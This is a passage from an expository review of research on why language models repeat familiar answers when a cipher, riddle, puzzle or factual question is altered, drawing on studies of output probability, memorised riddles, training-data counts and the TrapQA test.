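The two tasks also require different skills. Decoding "chanted" takes six or seven letter substitutions and no professional knowledge. To use Rosa's letter, a model must remember an exception to a legal rule and see that it applies. The cipher test also isn't a full paired design, because the researchers didn't limit the count to sentences whose originals the model could decode. GPT-4 failed on about half of the ordinary high-probability sentences.

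### How much the experiments can support

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, so they could mostly use prompts that simply asked for the answer. In the peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step. Its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on likely answers and common shifts. Giving models several worked examples in the prompt didn't remove the effects either.

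They argue that any setting with the predicted difference supports their claim, even if a model gets everything right in another setting. This is reasonable for a claim about what makes tasks harder, but it makes the claim difficult to refute and leaves open how large the effect will be in a particular model. For someone who wants to use a model for legal questions, a drop in accuracy from 97% to 53% is a serious problem, while a drop from 99% to 98% hardly matters.

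The experiments also can't isolate autoregressive training as the cause, because OpenAI had further trained both GPT models to follow instructions. The researchers expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences.

### Later models

The 2024 version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability had a significant effect in 23 of the 25 combinations of five models and five tasks. The exceptions were Claude 3 forming acronyms and Gemini 1.0 decoding ciphers, where Gemini scored 0% throughout. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, though it still did noticeably better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12. McCoy and colleagues also tested OLMo, an early relative of Olmo 3 with public training data. It scored 0% on most tasks, so the test couldn't show whether the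 effects follow the frequencies in a model's own corpus.

A partial repeat with GPT-4o found a large effect of output probability. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, encoded 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words with several shifts. When they simply asked GPT-4o to decode the texts, it wrote out the letter substitutions on its own before answering:

| Shift | Real words decoded correctly | Nonsense words decoded correctly |
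|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu think the model may have memorised the enciphered forms of some real words. That is plausible for a shift of 3, which is common online, but less plausible for shifts of 6 and 9. GPT-4o still did about twice as well on real words at those shifts, so a preference for likely output probably explains more of the gap there. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 texts of each type.

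In another test, GPT-4o had to write out a table of letter substitutions and then give the text. It got the substitutions right, but its accuracy on real words, for encoding and decoding combined, was 80% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 9. The model could state the rule for a rare shift and then fail to apply it. Similarly, a model could know that a signed memorandum is enough but fail to apply that exception to Rosa's letter.

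Rare shifts have become easier overall. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on seven-letter words encoded with all 25 shifts and prompted them to reason step by step. GPT-4o decoded 80% of the words and Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44%. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's in 2023, because a word is easier to decode than a sentence. The test also can't measure the effect of output probability, because all the words were high-probability. More detailed instructions helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they told the models how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other. With a shift of 10, GPT-4o often misplaced the letters S and T. Some errors on rare shifts therefore come from mistakes in carrying out the procedure, and rarity may matter mainly because a model has had less practice at it.

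In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured the preferences of three small models when the prompt contained no evidence. They gave the models strings of random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured some over others. The larger of two Gemma 3 models strongly preferred one low shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect Julius Caesar's use of a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts. These results directly measure something like a prior, but they don't show where it came from, since a model might also prefer certain numbers regardless of the cipher.

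The counting result has a parallel in much newer models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in longer and longer lists. The median model stopped counting reliably at 50 items, and the best reached 627. When models were beyond their limits, answers that were off by more than ten were often round numbers. This may help explain the earlier accuracy pattern, since a model that guesses a round number when it loses count will be right more often when the true count is round. However, Dai and Fan didn't measure how frequent the numbers are in text, and many of their models use reasoning training. They also found errors that frequency doesn't explain well, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers often being exactly 100 too low.

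Models that read images make a mistake much like "changed" for "chanted". Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered words in clearly printed documents and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. Shown "prbolem", many models write "problem". When the researchers scrambled the letters inside English words, 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on those words restored the original, as did 59% of the errors by olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents. Traditional text-recognition programs, which contain almost no information about which words are likely, never did this. In one model that Lee and colleagues examined internally, rewriting happened only when the model's representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original.

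They attribute the differences between types of system to how strongly each relies on knowledge of which text is likely. But Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, never changed a scrambled English word back to the original, and the alterations raised its error rate in English by at most 0.23 percentage points. A model can evidently learn a lot about which words are likely and still copy an unlikely one when it reads the letters well enough.

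## Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Unlike the cipher tests, well-known riddles have a famous answer that a model can give by mistake when the riddle is altered. Websites have copied the original riddles and their solutions for years, while a recently altered version probably appears in no training text. Riddles also need little expertise. A model may get the question about Rosa's letter wrong because it never learned the exception for signed memoranda, but missing knowledge surely doesn't explain a failure to work out that a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday.

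One drawback of riddles is that a question ending in "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. A model may therefore respond as if there were a trick because the question resembles riddles in general, not because this particular riddle was in its training data. That might still be an effect of frequency, but the frequency of the whole genre. Legal questions don't suggest a trick in the same way.

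### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. In one original, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none of them gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas. In the cowboy riddle given to the models, the horse is called Sunday and the stay is one night.

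Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, each time giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its marks. The researchers also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six questions each.

| | Accuracy, original riddles | Accuracy, altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
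| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The human scores show that the altered riddles aren't hard in themselves, but not that people who know a riddle by heart would read the altered version more carefully. Participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 cases, and the researchers excluded those answers, so almost none of the participants had a remembered answer that could override the changed fact.

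In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, models looked for a trick. This figure would include errors where a model invented a new trick, so it isn't quite the rate of answer override. But under the lenient scoring, an answer in which a horse called Sunday leaves on Monday counted as correct, although it keeps the original trick. The gap between original and altered riddles was somewhat wider under stricter scoring.

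A few of the pairs also reveal little. In one original, the question is which is largest out of a circle, a square and a triangle, and the answer is "triangle" because the word has the most letters. The altered version has a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. "Rectangle" has the most letters too, so a model that counts letters still gets it right.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. But they turned this mode off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking level is high by default, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists no way to turn thinking off in Gemini 2.5 Pro. So both models probably used thinking, which might help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop of the nine models, from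 96% to 86%. Thinking can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 47%.

### Knowing the original better

The most useful part of the study is the memorisation test, in which the models had to continue each original riddle from its first 40%. The researchers chose 40% after a pilot because the first 20% is often too short to identify the riddle, and after 60% little remains except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess.

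The researchers scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real ending, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. All nine models scored at least 0.8 on the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. Six did on the riddle about a map, which has cities but no houses. There were other riddles that no model could recite.

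| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

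Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that rarely recalled a riddle did best on the altered versions. But models differ in many ways, so Fascendini and colleagues also checked whether a model's recall of a particular riddle predicted its accuracy on that riddle and on the altered version. Better recall was associated with higher accuracy on the original (odds ratio 1.43) and lower accuracy on the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

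The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one. The odds ratio here is the number by which those odds are multiplied when the recall score rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference from the average. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, its odds are 1 to 1. If its recall of the original were one standard deviation better, the odds would be 0.76 to 1, a chance of about 43%. For an original riddle that the model has an 85% chance of solving, the same increase would raise the odds from about 5.7 to 8.1 and the chance to 89%. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratio were 1.10 to 1.84 for the originals and 0.64 to 0.90 for the altered riddles. Neither includes 1, which would mean no relationship.

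This pattern is better evidence for the frequency explanation than the drop from 84.9% to 50.7%. The drop could also have occurred because some altered riddles may be confusing, or because the models may expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle. Neither would explain why a model does worse on the altered versions of the riddles it knows best. General ability can't explain the pattern either, because a more capable model should do better on both versions. But if the remembered answer competes with the changed fact, knowing the original riddle should help a model answer the original and hurt it on the altered version.

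The result is only a correlation, and riddles that models know well may differ from the rest in other ways. Many of the well-known ones are short "What am I?" riddles, for example, and removing the trick from one of those may produce a stranger question than removing it from a story. The analysis accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability, but that doesn't rule out every other difference between the riddles as the cause.

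The effect is also modest, and the table contains an exception. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, yet one solved 35% of the altered versions and the other 86%. Evidently, a model can recall the original riddle without repeating its answer. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two models may have similar priors but weight the changed fact very differently.

### Recall is only a stand-in for frequency

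Fascendini and colleagues didn't count how often each riddle appears in training text, and for most of these models no outsider could. Whether a model can recall a riddle is a reasonable substitute for that count, because models memorise repeated text more readily. But memorisation also increases with model size and the amount of context in the prompt, as *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. A large model might therefore recite a riddle that a small model can't, even if the riddle appeared equally often in both models' training data.

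Post-training probably affects the scores too. GPT-5.4 at first refused to continue four of the 30 riddles, and the researchers had to ask again. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles but reproduced only one nearly word for word, so its 3% in the table understates how well it learned them.

A model can complete a passage that it never saw in that exact form. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models did this, and repeats the test after removing exact copies of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data. A model may have seen many slightly different versions of a riddle, which is still a kind of frequency, but a count of exact copies would miss it.

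*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) gives another reason for caution, and its researchers did know the number of copies. They took sentences from a training corpus, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, and made sure the edited sentence appeared nowhere in the corpus. Models gave the original sentence a higher probability in at least 92% of pairs. Averaged over the tokens, the original was typically about 1.5 times as probable as the edited sentence.

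If memory of the exact sentence caused this preference, the preference should be stronger for sentences with more copies. It wasn't in the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In a model with 13 billion, the gap in log probability per token grew from 0.33 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, but the margins of error overlapped. The paper's main explanation is that the author's own word suits the sentence better. Original riddles may have a similar advantage, because their trick is intact and they make sense as riddles. A question about how three girls with three umbrellas stayed dry is odd, however many copies of the original there are.

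### The surgeon's riddle

Sometimes the wording of a single answer shows that a model is drawing on the original puzzle. In the surgeon's riddle, as given in *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a father and son have a traffic accident. The father dies, and the surgeon sees the boy in the operating room and cries out that he is "my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

The prompt engineer Riley Goodside wrote an altered version about "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". The surgeon says he can't operate because the boy is his son, and the question is how this is possible. There is nothing to solve, because Goodside has already described the surgeon as the boy's father.

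The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, describes trying this on Claude Sonnet 4, which answered that the boy had two fathers. In the transcript he posted on GitHub (simonw, 2025), the model suggests that the surgeon is one father and "the man who died in the crash" is the other. The prompt mentions neither a crash nor a dead man, so these details almost certainly came from the original puzzle. The model also noted that this version specifies a male surgeon, so it had picked up the changed fact but fitted it into the old story. When Willison asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, the model agreed immediately, so the correct answer wasn't too difficult for it.

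Under the formula for paired designs, the answer "two fathers" wouldn't count as override, because the usual answer to the original puzzle is "his mother". The formula can therefore miss errors in which the familiar version plainly influenced the answer. An answer that would count appears in a conversation shared by a user of Le Chat, Mistral AI's chatbot. Given the same prompt, the model answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which contradicts the first line of the question. Both examples are single answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, so they illustrate the error but don't show how common it is.

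Anthropic evidently knew about the problem. The system prompt for Claude 3.7, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, included an instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word to check for a new variant. Anthropic left this instruction out of Claude 4's system prompt. Willison put it back, but Sonnet 4 still couldn't solve the altered riddle without a lot more prompting.

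### Phantom recall and stricter prompts

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested stricter instructions on more puzzles. The researchers use "phantom recall" to mean confidently giving a remembered solution that no longer fits. They started with 25 puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions, usually by changing a number or a condition to make the puzzle trivial. Most of the originals came from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and collections of brainteasers. The researchers generated some of the others with ChatGPT and then edited them, so some originals may have been unfamiliar to the models.

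The test covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 59.7% of the altered puzzles, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o solved only 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

In the usual version of one puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the question is how likely they are to collide. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 out of 8 cases, so the answer is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One model's answer explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

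In that answer, the model detected the change and then undid it. This is partly reasonable, because "randomly pick the clockwise direction" sounds like a mistake, much like "a bridge of their owl" in the cipher tests. The answer about hungry lions is harder to defend. In the usual riddle, a condemned man can safely choose a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the puzzle was changed to three days, a model still gave the remembered answer of the lions and supported it with the false claim that they would be dead or very weak by then.

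The altered Monty Hall problem in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* also requires a calculation, and it looks less like the original. Two of the three doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door the contestant didn't choose, picking at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

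If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have shown either sheep and would have shown the ordinary one only half the time. The valuable sheep is twice as likely to be behind the contestant's door as behind the other closed door, so the contestant should stay. Several models still answered "switch", which suggests that override doesn't need nearly identical wording, though the problem is hard enough that some models may just have miscalculated.

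The same paper includes classic paradoxes reworded without changing their answers. Rewording lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average, so familiar wording helps models when the familiar answer is right. This agrees with the finding that better recall of a riddle is associated with higher accuracy on its original version.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that override and overcomplicated reasoning account for most of the errors on their altered puzzles, and that models solve nearly all the originals. But they report scores for the altered puzzles as a whole, not for pairs, so the scores don't give an override rate. Their detailed error analysis doesn't give one either, because its categories don't show whether the final answer was the original's. The analysis breaks 50 written solutions by the five open models into steps. About half the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% reached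 a wrong conclusion. The most common faults in the premises were relying on too little evidence, assuming something the puzzle didn't state, and misrepresenting its clues. Changing "the clockwise direction" to "a direction" would be an example of the last.

Finally, the researchers gave the open models a stricter prompt, telling them to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the answer against the question. They also told the models not to use memorised solutions or assume the standard interpretation.

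| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

All five models improved, so they could have avoided some of their errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the instructions for working through the problem and the prohibitions helped more together than separately. But without a count of how often the models repeated the original answers before and after, the improvement could come from more careful reasoning in general rather than less override. Even with the stricter prompt, four of the five models got more than 60% of the altered puzzles wrong.

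## Counts from training data and what they predict

A model's ability to recite a riddle is an indirect sign of how often the riddle appeared in its training text. When that text is public, researchers can count the appearances directly. They first have to decide what to count, because an answer can be popular, meaning common in text generally, or associated with a particular kind of case, meaning common in text about that kind of case.

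Popularity and association can predict opposite answers. Suppose that 80% of all contract disputes in the invented corpus end with an enforceable contract, but only about 2% of those over oral land sales do. Popularity then predicts "enforceable" in Rosa's case, which is right, while association predicts "unenforceable". If models mostly followed popularity, frequency couldn't explain the mistake about Rosa's letter.

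### How researchers count

The first OLMo models were trained on Dolma, an open corpus that anyone can search. The version used in *Counting Clues* has 3.4 billion documents and 2.6 trillion tokens. The search tool Infini-gram can count how often a phrase appears in a corpus of this size, and how often two phrases appear near each other.

Infini-gram matches tokens, and a phrase's tokens change if it starts with a capital letter or follows a space. The researchers therefore searched for several forms of each medical term and added up the counts. They didn't combine synonyms, so "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" had separate counts. Infini-gram counts two phrases as appearing together only if they fall within a window of 1,000 tokens, and it estimates this count if either phrase appears more than 500,000 times.

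Counts of how often two terms appear together depend somewhat on the window of text used. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared counts from whole documents with counts from the shorter sequences that OLMo processed during training. The two were very close, but the whole-document counts were slightly higher, presumably because two terms far apart in a long document may never have been in the same training sequence.

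A more serious problem is that two terms can appear together without the text stating how they are related. Nadkarni and colleagues checked documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris". Most were broadly relevant, but only some contained enough information to answer the question. Legal rules would probably be harder to count this way, because a page that mentions an oral land sale and the word "unenforceable" might be explaining the exception for signed memoranda.

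For models with secret training data, researchers use stand-ins for the counts:

- **Word frequency.** Fouilhé and colleagues took the frequency of country names from a public word list based on web pages, Wikipedia and news.
- **Page views.** Hu and colleagues scored scientists' fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia pages.
- **Verbatim recall.** This is the measure in the riddle memorisation test.

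Some evidence supports using recall to estimate how often a model saw a string in training. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on an artificial language in which some strings were more frequent than others. The models learned to recite the most frequent string first and the least frequent one last. But measures of memorisation that discount what a model could have predicted without seeing the string didn't follow frequency, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. Recall is therefore a better guide to frequency than memorisation in general.

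### Frequency and knowledge of facts

Early studies found that models do better on things that are frequent in their training text. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did arithmetic more accurately with common numbers. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered a factual question more accurately if more documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. They also removed all such documents for some of the questions, which took out about 30% of the training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model did worse on those questions.

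*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same pattern in recall of scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained about 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models. On rare topics the models made up references that followed a template, and on very common ones their recall levelled off.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the effect directly in two OLMo 2 models. They chose facts that a model had just learned, then retrained it from the previous saved copy without the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer to that type of question would achieve. The learning disappeared only when they removed every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the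 documents, compared with at most 5% in the first test.

These studies leave little doubt that frequency helps a model learn facts. Answer override is different because it depends on which of two pieces of information determines the model's answer. Frequency could even reduce override, since topics that people write about often will also have more text about their exceptions.

### Diagnosing by counting

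If frequency determines a model's answers, a program that only counts should give answers similar to those of a model trained on the same text. *Counting Clues* tested this on 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks for the most likely of five diagnoses.

GPT-4o extracted five clinical findings from each question. The program then used Bayes' rule with two estimates from the corpus. The prior probability of a diagnosis was its share of the text, and the likelihood of a finding was the fraction of the diagnosis's mentions that had the finding nearby. The program multiplied these together as if the findings were independent of each other once the diagnosis is known, a method called *naive Bayes*. In logarithms, the score of a diagnosis d is

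score(d) = Σ log(C(d, x) + δ) − (k − 1) × log(C(d) + δ)

Here C(d) is the number of times diagnosis d appears, C(d, x) is the number of times it appears near finding x, and k is the number of findings. The sum runs over the findings, and δ is a small number added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

The minus sign means that a diagnosis gains nothing from being mentioned often in texts that don't mention the findings, so the score depends far more on how closely a disease is associated with the findings than on how often it is mentioned. Suppose a common disease appears 100,000 times, including 2,000 times near each of five findings, and a rarer disease appears 10,000 times, including 1,000 times near each finding. The common disease starts with an advantage of 10 to 1. But each finding is five times as typical of the rarer disease, because it is near 10% of that disease's mentions and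 only 2% of the common one's. Together, the five findings favour the rarer disease by 3,125 to 1, so it comes out ahead by about 312 to 1.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Counts from Dolma | 46.7% |
| OLMo 7B, trained on Dolma | 44.1% |
| Counts from RedPajama, an open dataset modelled on LLaMA's training data | 44.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 47.0% |

The program performed about as well as the models, but it often got different questions right. The Dolma program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, the program alone on 21.9%, and OLMo alone on 19.3%. If their successes had been independent, both would have been right on about 20.6% (46.7% × 44.1%). Their similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that OLMo was effectively counting, and the researchers conclude that language models use some other mechanism.

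Shared wrong answers are more relevant to override, and their rate can be calculated from the published figures. OLMo and the program chose the same answer on 38.3% of the questions, and 64.7% of those answers were correct, so they agreed on a wrong diagnosis on about 13.5% of the questions. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, the figure would have been about 7%. OLMo's mistakes therefore do lean towards diagnoses that the counts favour. This isn't strong evidence that the counts caused them, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and both methods could choose the same ones.

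The study also can't show how counts behave when a fact changes, because the exam questions were unaltered. The program would have trouble with many alterations because it ignored findings that a patient does not have. This made almost no difference here, since only 16 of the questions had any such findings among those extracted. But a question writer could easily change a diagnosis by stating that the patient has no fever, and the program would drop that fact. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

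### Two scientists who fit one description

Hu and colleagues built the TrapQA test to accompany their latent key-task theorem. In its scientist questions, a well-known association conflicts with one decisive fact. The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and found the pairs with the most similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one out. Filtering left 2,925 questions.

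One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize.

The models also answered two probe questions in separate conversations. In this case, the questions were whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. If a model gets both right and still chooses Einstein, it probably had the knowledge it needed and failed to use it. In another version of the test, the prompt included full profiles of both scientists. The table gives the error rates at low and high thinking settings, which for DeepSeek are separate non-reasoning and reasoning modes.

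| Model and thinking setting | Errors, names only | Errors when both probes were right | Errors, full profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
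| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini made slightly more errors with it. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions.

Missing knowledge accounts for only some of the errors. Claude made 699 errors at the low setting, and in 61% of them it had answered both probes correctly. For every model and setting, at most 5.5% of the errors were on questions where the model got both probes wrong. But the probes may overstate what the models knew, because they are yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

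In all eight settings, models that got only one probe right made more errors if they had missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than if they had missed the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 46% in the first case and 32% in the second. In the example, knowing that Einstein won the prize is more useful than knowing that Witten didn't.

The full profiles nearly eliminated the errors. They let the models look up which scientist has the prize instead of recalling it. The equivalent for Rosa's case would be to put the statute of frauds in the prompt next to her letter. If legal questions work the same way, models should repeat the textbook answer mainly when they have to recall the exception, and rarely when they can read it in the prompt.

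The scientist questions can't be used to calculate a rate of answer override, because they have no original version in which the familiar answer is correct. Similar errors occur outside science. In a further set of 1,500 questions, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of those about athletes, 10% of those about musicians and 17% of those about buildings.

### Do models choose the more famous name?

If popularity were behind these errors, models should make more of them when the wrong scientist is the famous one. Hu and colleagues checked this with their fame score and found the opposite in all eight settings. These are three of them:

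| Model and thinking setting | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous | Errors when the wrong scientist was not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Questions were also easier when they involved very famous scientists. GPT-5.2 with high thinking had an error rate of 5.1% when at least one of the pair was in the top 1% for fame, and 10.9% otherwise.

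A preference for famous names could still exist but be outweighed, because models have learned more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. The cases where a model got exactly one probe right help to separate the two effects. In these cases the model had given the same answer to both probes, for example that both scientists won the prize, so its answers did not favour either scientist. A preference for famous names should have been easiest to see here.

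In these cases, the models chose the more famous scientist between 45% and 50% of the time. Even with no preference for famous names, they would likely have done so slightly less than half the time, because they were right more often than not and the right scientist was usually the less famous one. But a strong preference for famous names would have pushed the figure well above 50%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models follow associations between a person and a particular institution, award, role or field. This fits the results, but they didn't test it with counts from training text. They would need to check whether errors are more common when the wrong scientist appears more often in that text with the details in the description.

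### Everyday choices

TrapQA also has 500 questions about everyday choices, each with two options. Hu and colleagues started from Small World of Words, a large collection of the first words that people think of when given another word. This is another stand-in for frequency, but it measures association rather than popularity. GPT turned the associations into short scenes in which the obvious choice won't work. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and one model, asked whether to bring the tractor or walk there without it, answered that it was better to walk.

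DeepSeek's non-reasoning model got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models failed. These questions are closer to answer override than the scientist questions are, because the prompt states the decisive fact and using it takes only common sense. But like the scientist questions, they have no original version to compare with.

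Some of the answers counted as errors are also debatable. In one question, a payroll department scans receipts, a toll agency gives refunds only for the original receipt, and the model has to decide what to submit to payroll. The official answer is a copy, but payroll could scan the original and give it back. Questions about originals and copies were among those the models missed most often, and at least one model failed on 15 of the 29. At least some of those failures may be due to the questions rather than the models.

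### Countries and their capitals

Fouilhé and colleagues used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries in their test with false capitals, such as London for Poland. They sorted the countries into ten groups by how common their names are and recorded how often each model gave the real capital from memory.

| Model | Remembered answers, rarest tenth of countries | Remembered answers, most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
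| Pythia 160M | 5% | 2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 18% | 80% |
| Pythia 12B | 11% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Base 4B | 2% | 66% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 3B | 59% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Base 14B | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 9% |

By the researchers' criteria, 17 of the 31 models clearly relied more on memory for common countries. Seven others showed a weaker form of the pattern, six showed no clear pattern, and one showed a slight opposite pattern.

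The exceptions aren't equally informative. The post-trained Qwen3 14B almost always repeated the false capital, so frequency could hardly make a difference. Qwen3-Base 14B is a better counterexample, because it gave the real capital about a quarter of the time for both rare and common countries.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations for the exceptions. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even the least-mentioned countries well enough for frequency to stop mattering. Or the word list may be a poor match for Qwen3's training data, which isn't public. If the first explanation is right, the effect of frequency should shrink as training sets grow. It would probably last longest for material much rarer than capital cities, such as exceptions to legal rules.

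Frequency alone can't explain the Pythia results. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so the counts are the same for each. Yet for the most common countries, the share of remembered answers ranges from 2% in the smallest model to 80% in the one with 2.8 billion parameters. Across all 31 models, larger ones tended to rely more on memory. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained models on random tokens, the larger models mistakenly gave the more frequent ending more often.

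The wording of the question can matter even more. After the same false statements, Qwen3 14B gave the real capital 0% of the time when the prompt was a question beginning "What is the capital of", and 95% of the time when it was an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The country and the training data were the same in both cases. Fouilhé and colleagues compared rare and common countries using only the question form, so the pattern could look quite different with another wording. They also limited answers to 10 tokens, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

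This experiment can't distinguish popularity from association either, because a country that people write about more often also appears more often with its capital.

### Popularity or association

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define the strength of an association in a way that separates it from popularity:

association = log [P(answer | part of the prompt) / P(answer)]

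The association is zero if that part of the prompt doesn't change the probability of the answer, however common the answer is. In the example at the start of this section, "unenforceable" is the outcome in 20% of all contract disputes and 98% of those over oral land sales, which makes it almost five times as likely in oral land sales as in contract disputes generally.

Their main example is a prompt about a successful singer from New York whose name starts with "El". OLMo suggested singers who weren't born there. When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John became a more likely answer. He wrote songs for the film, so mentioning its title strengthened the association even though the added sentence gave no reason to think of him.

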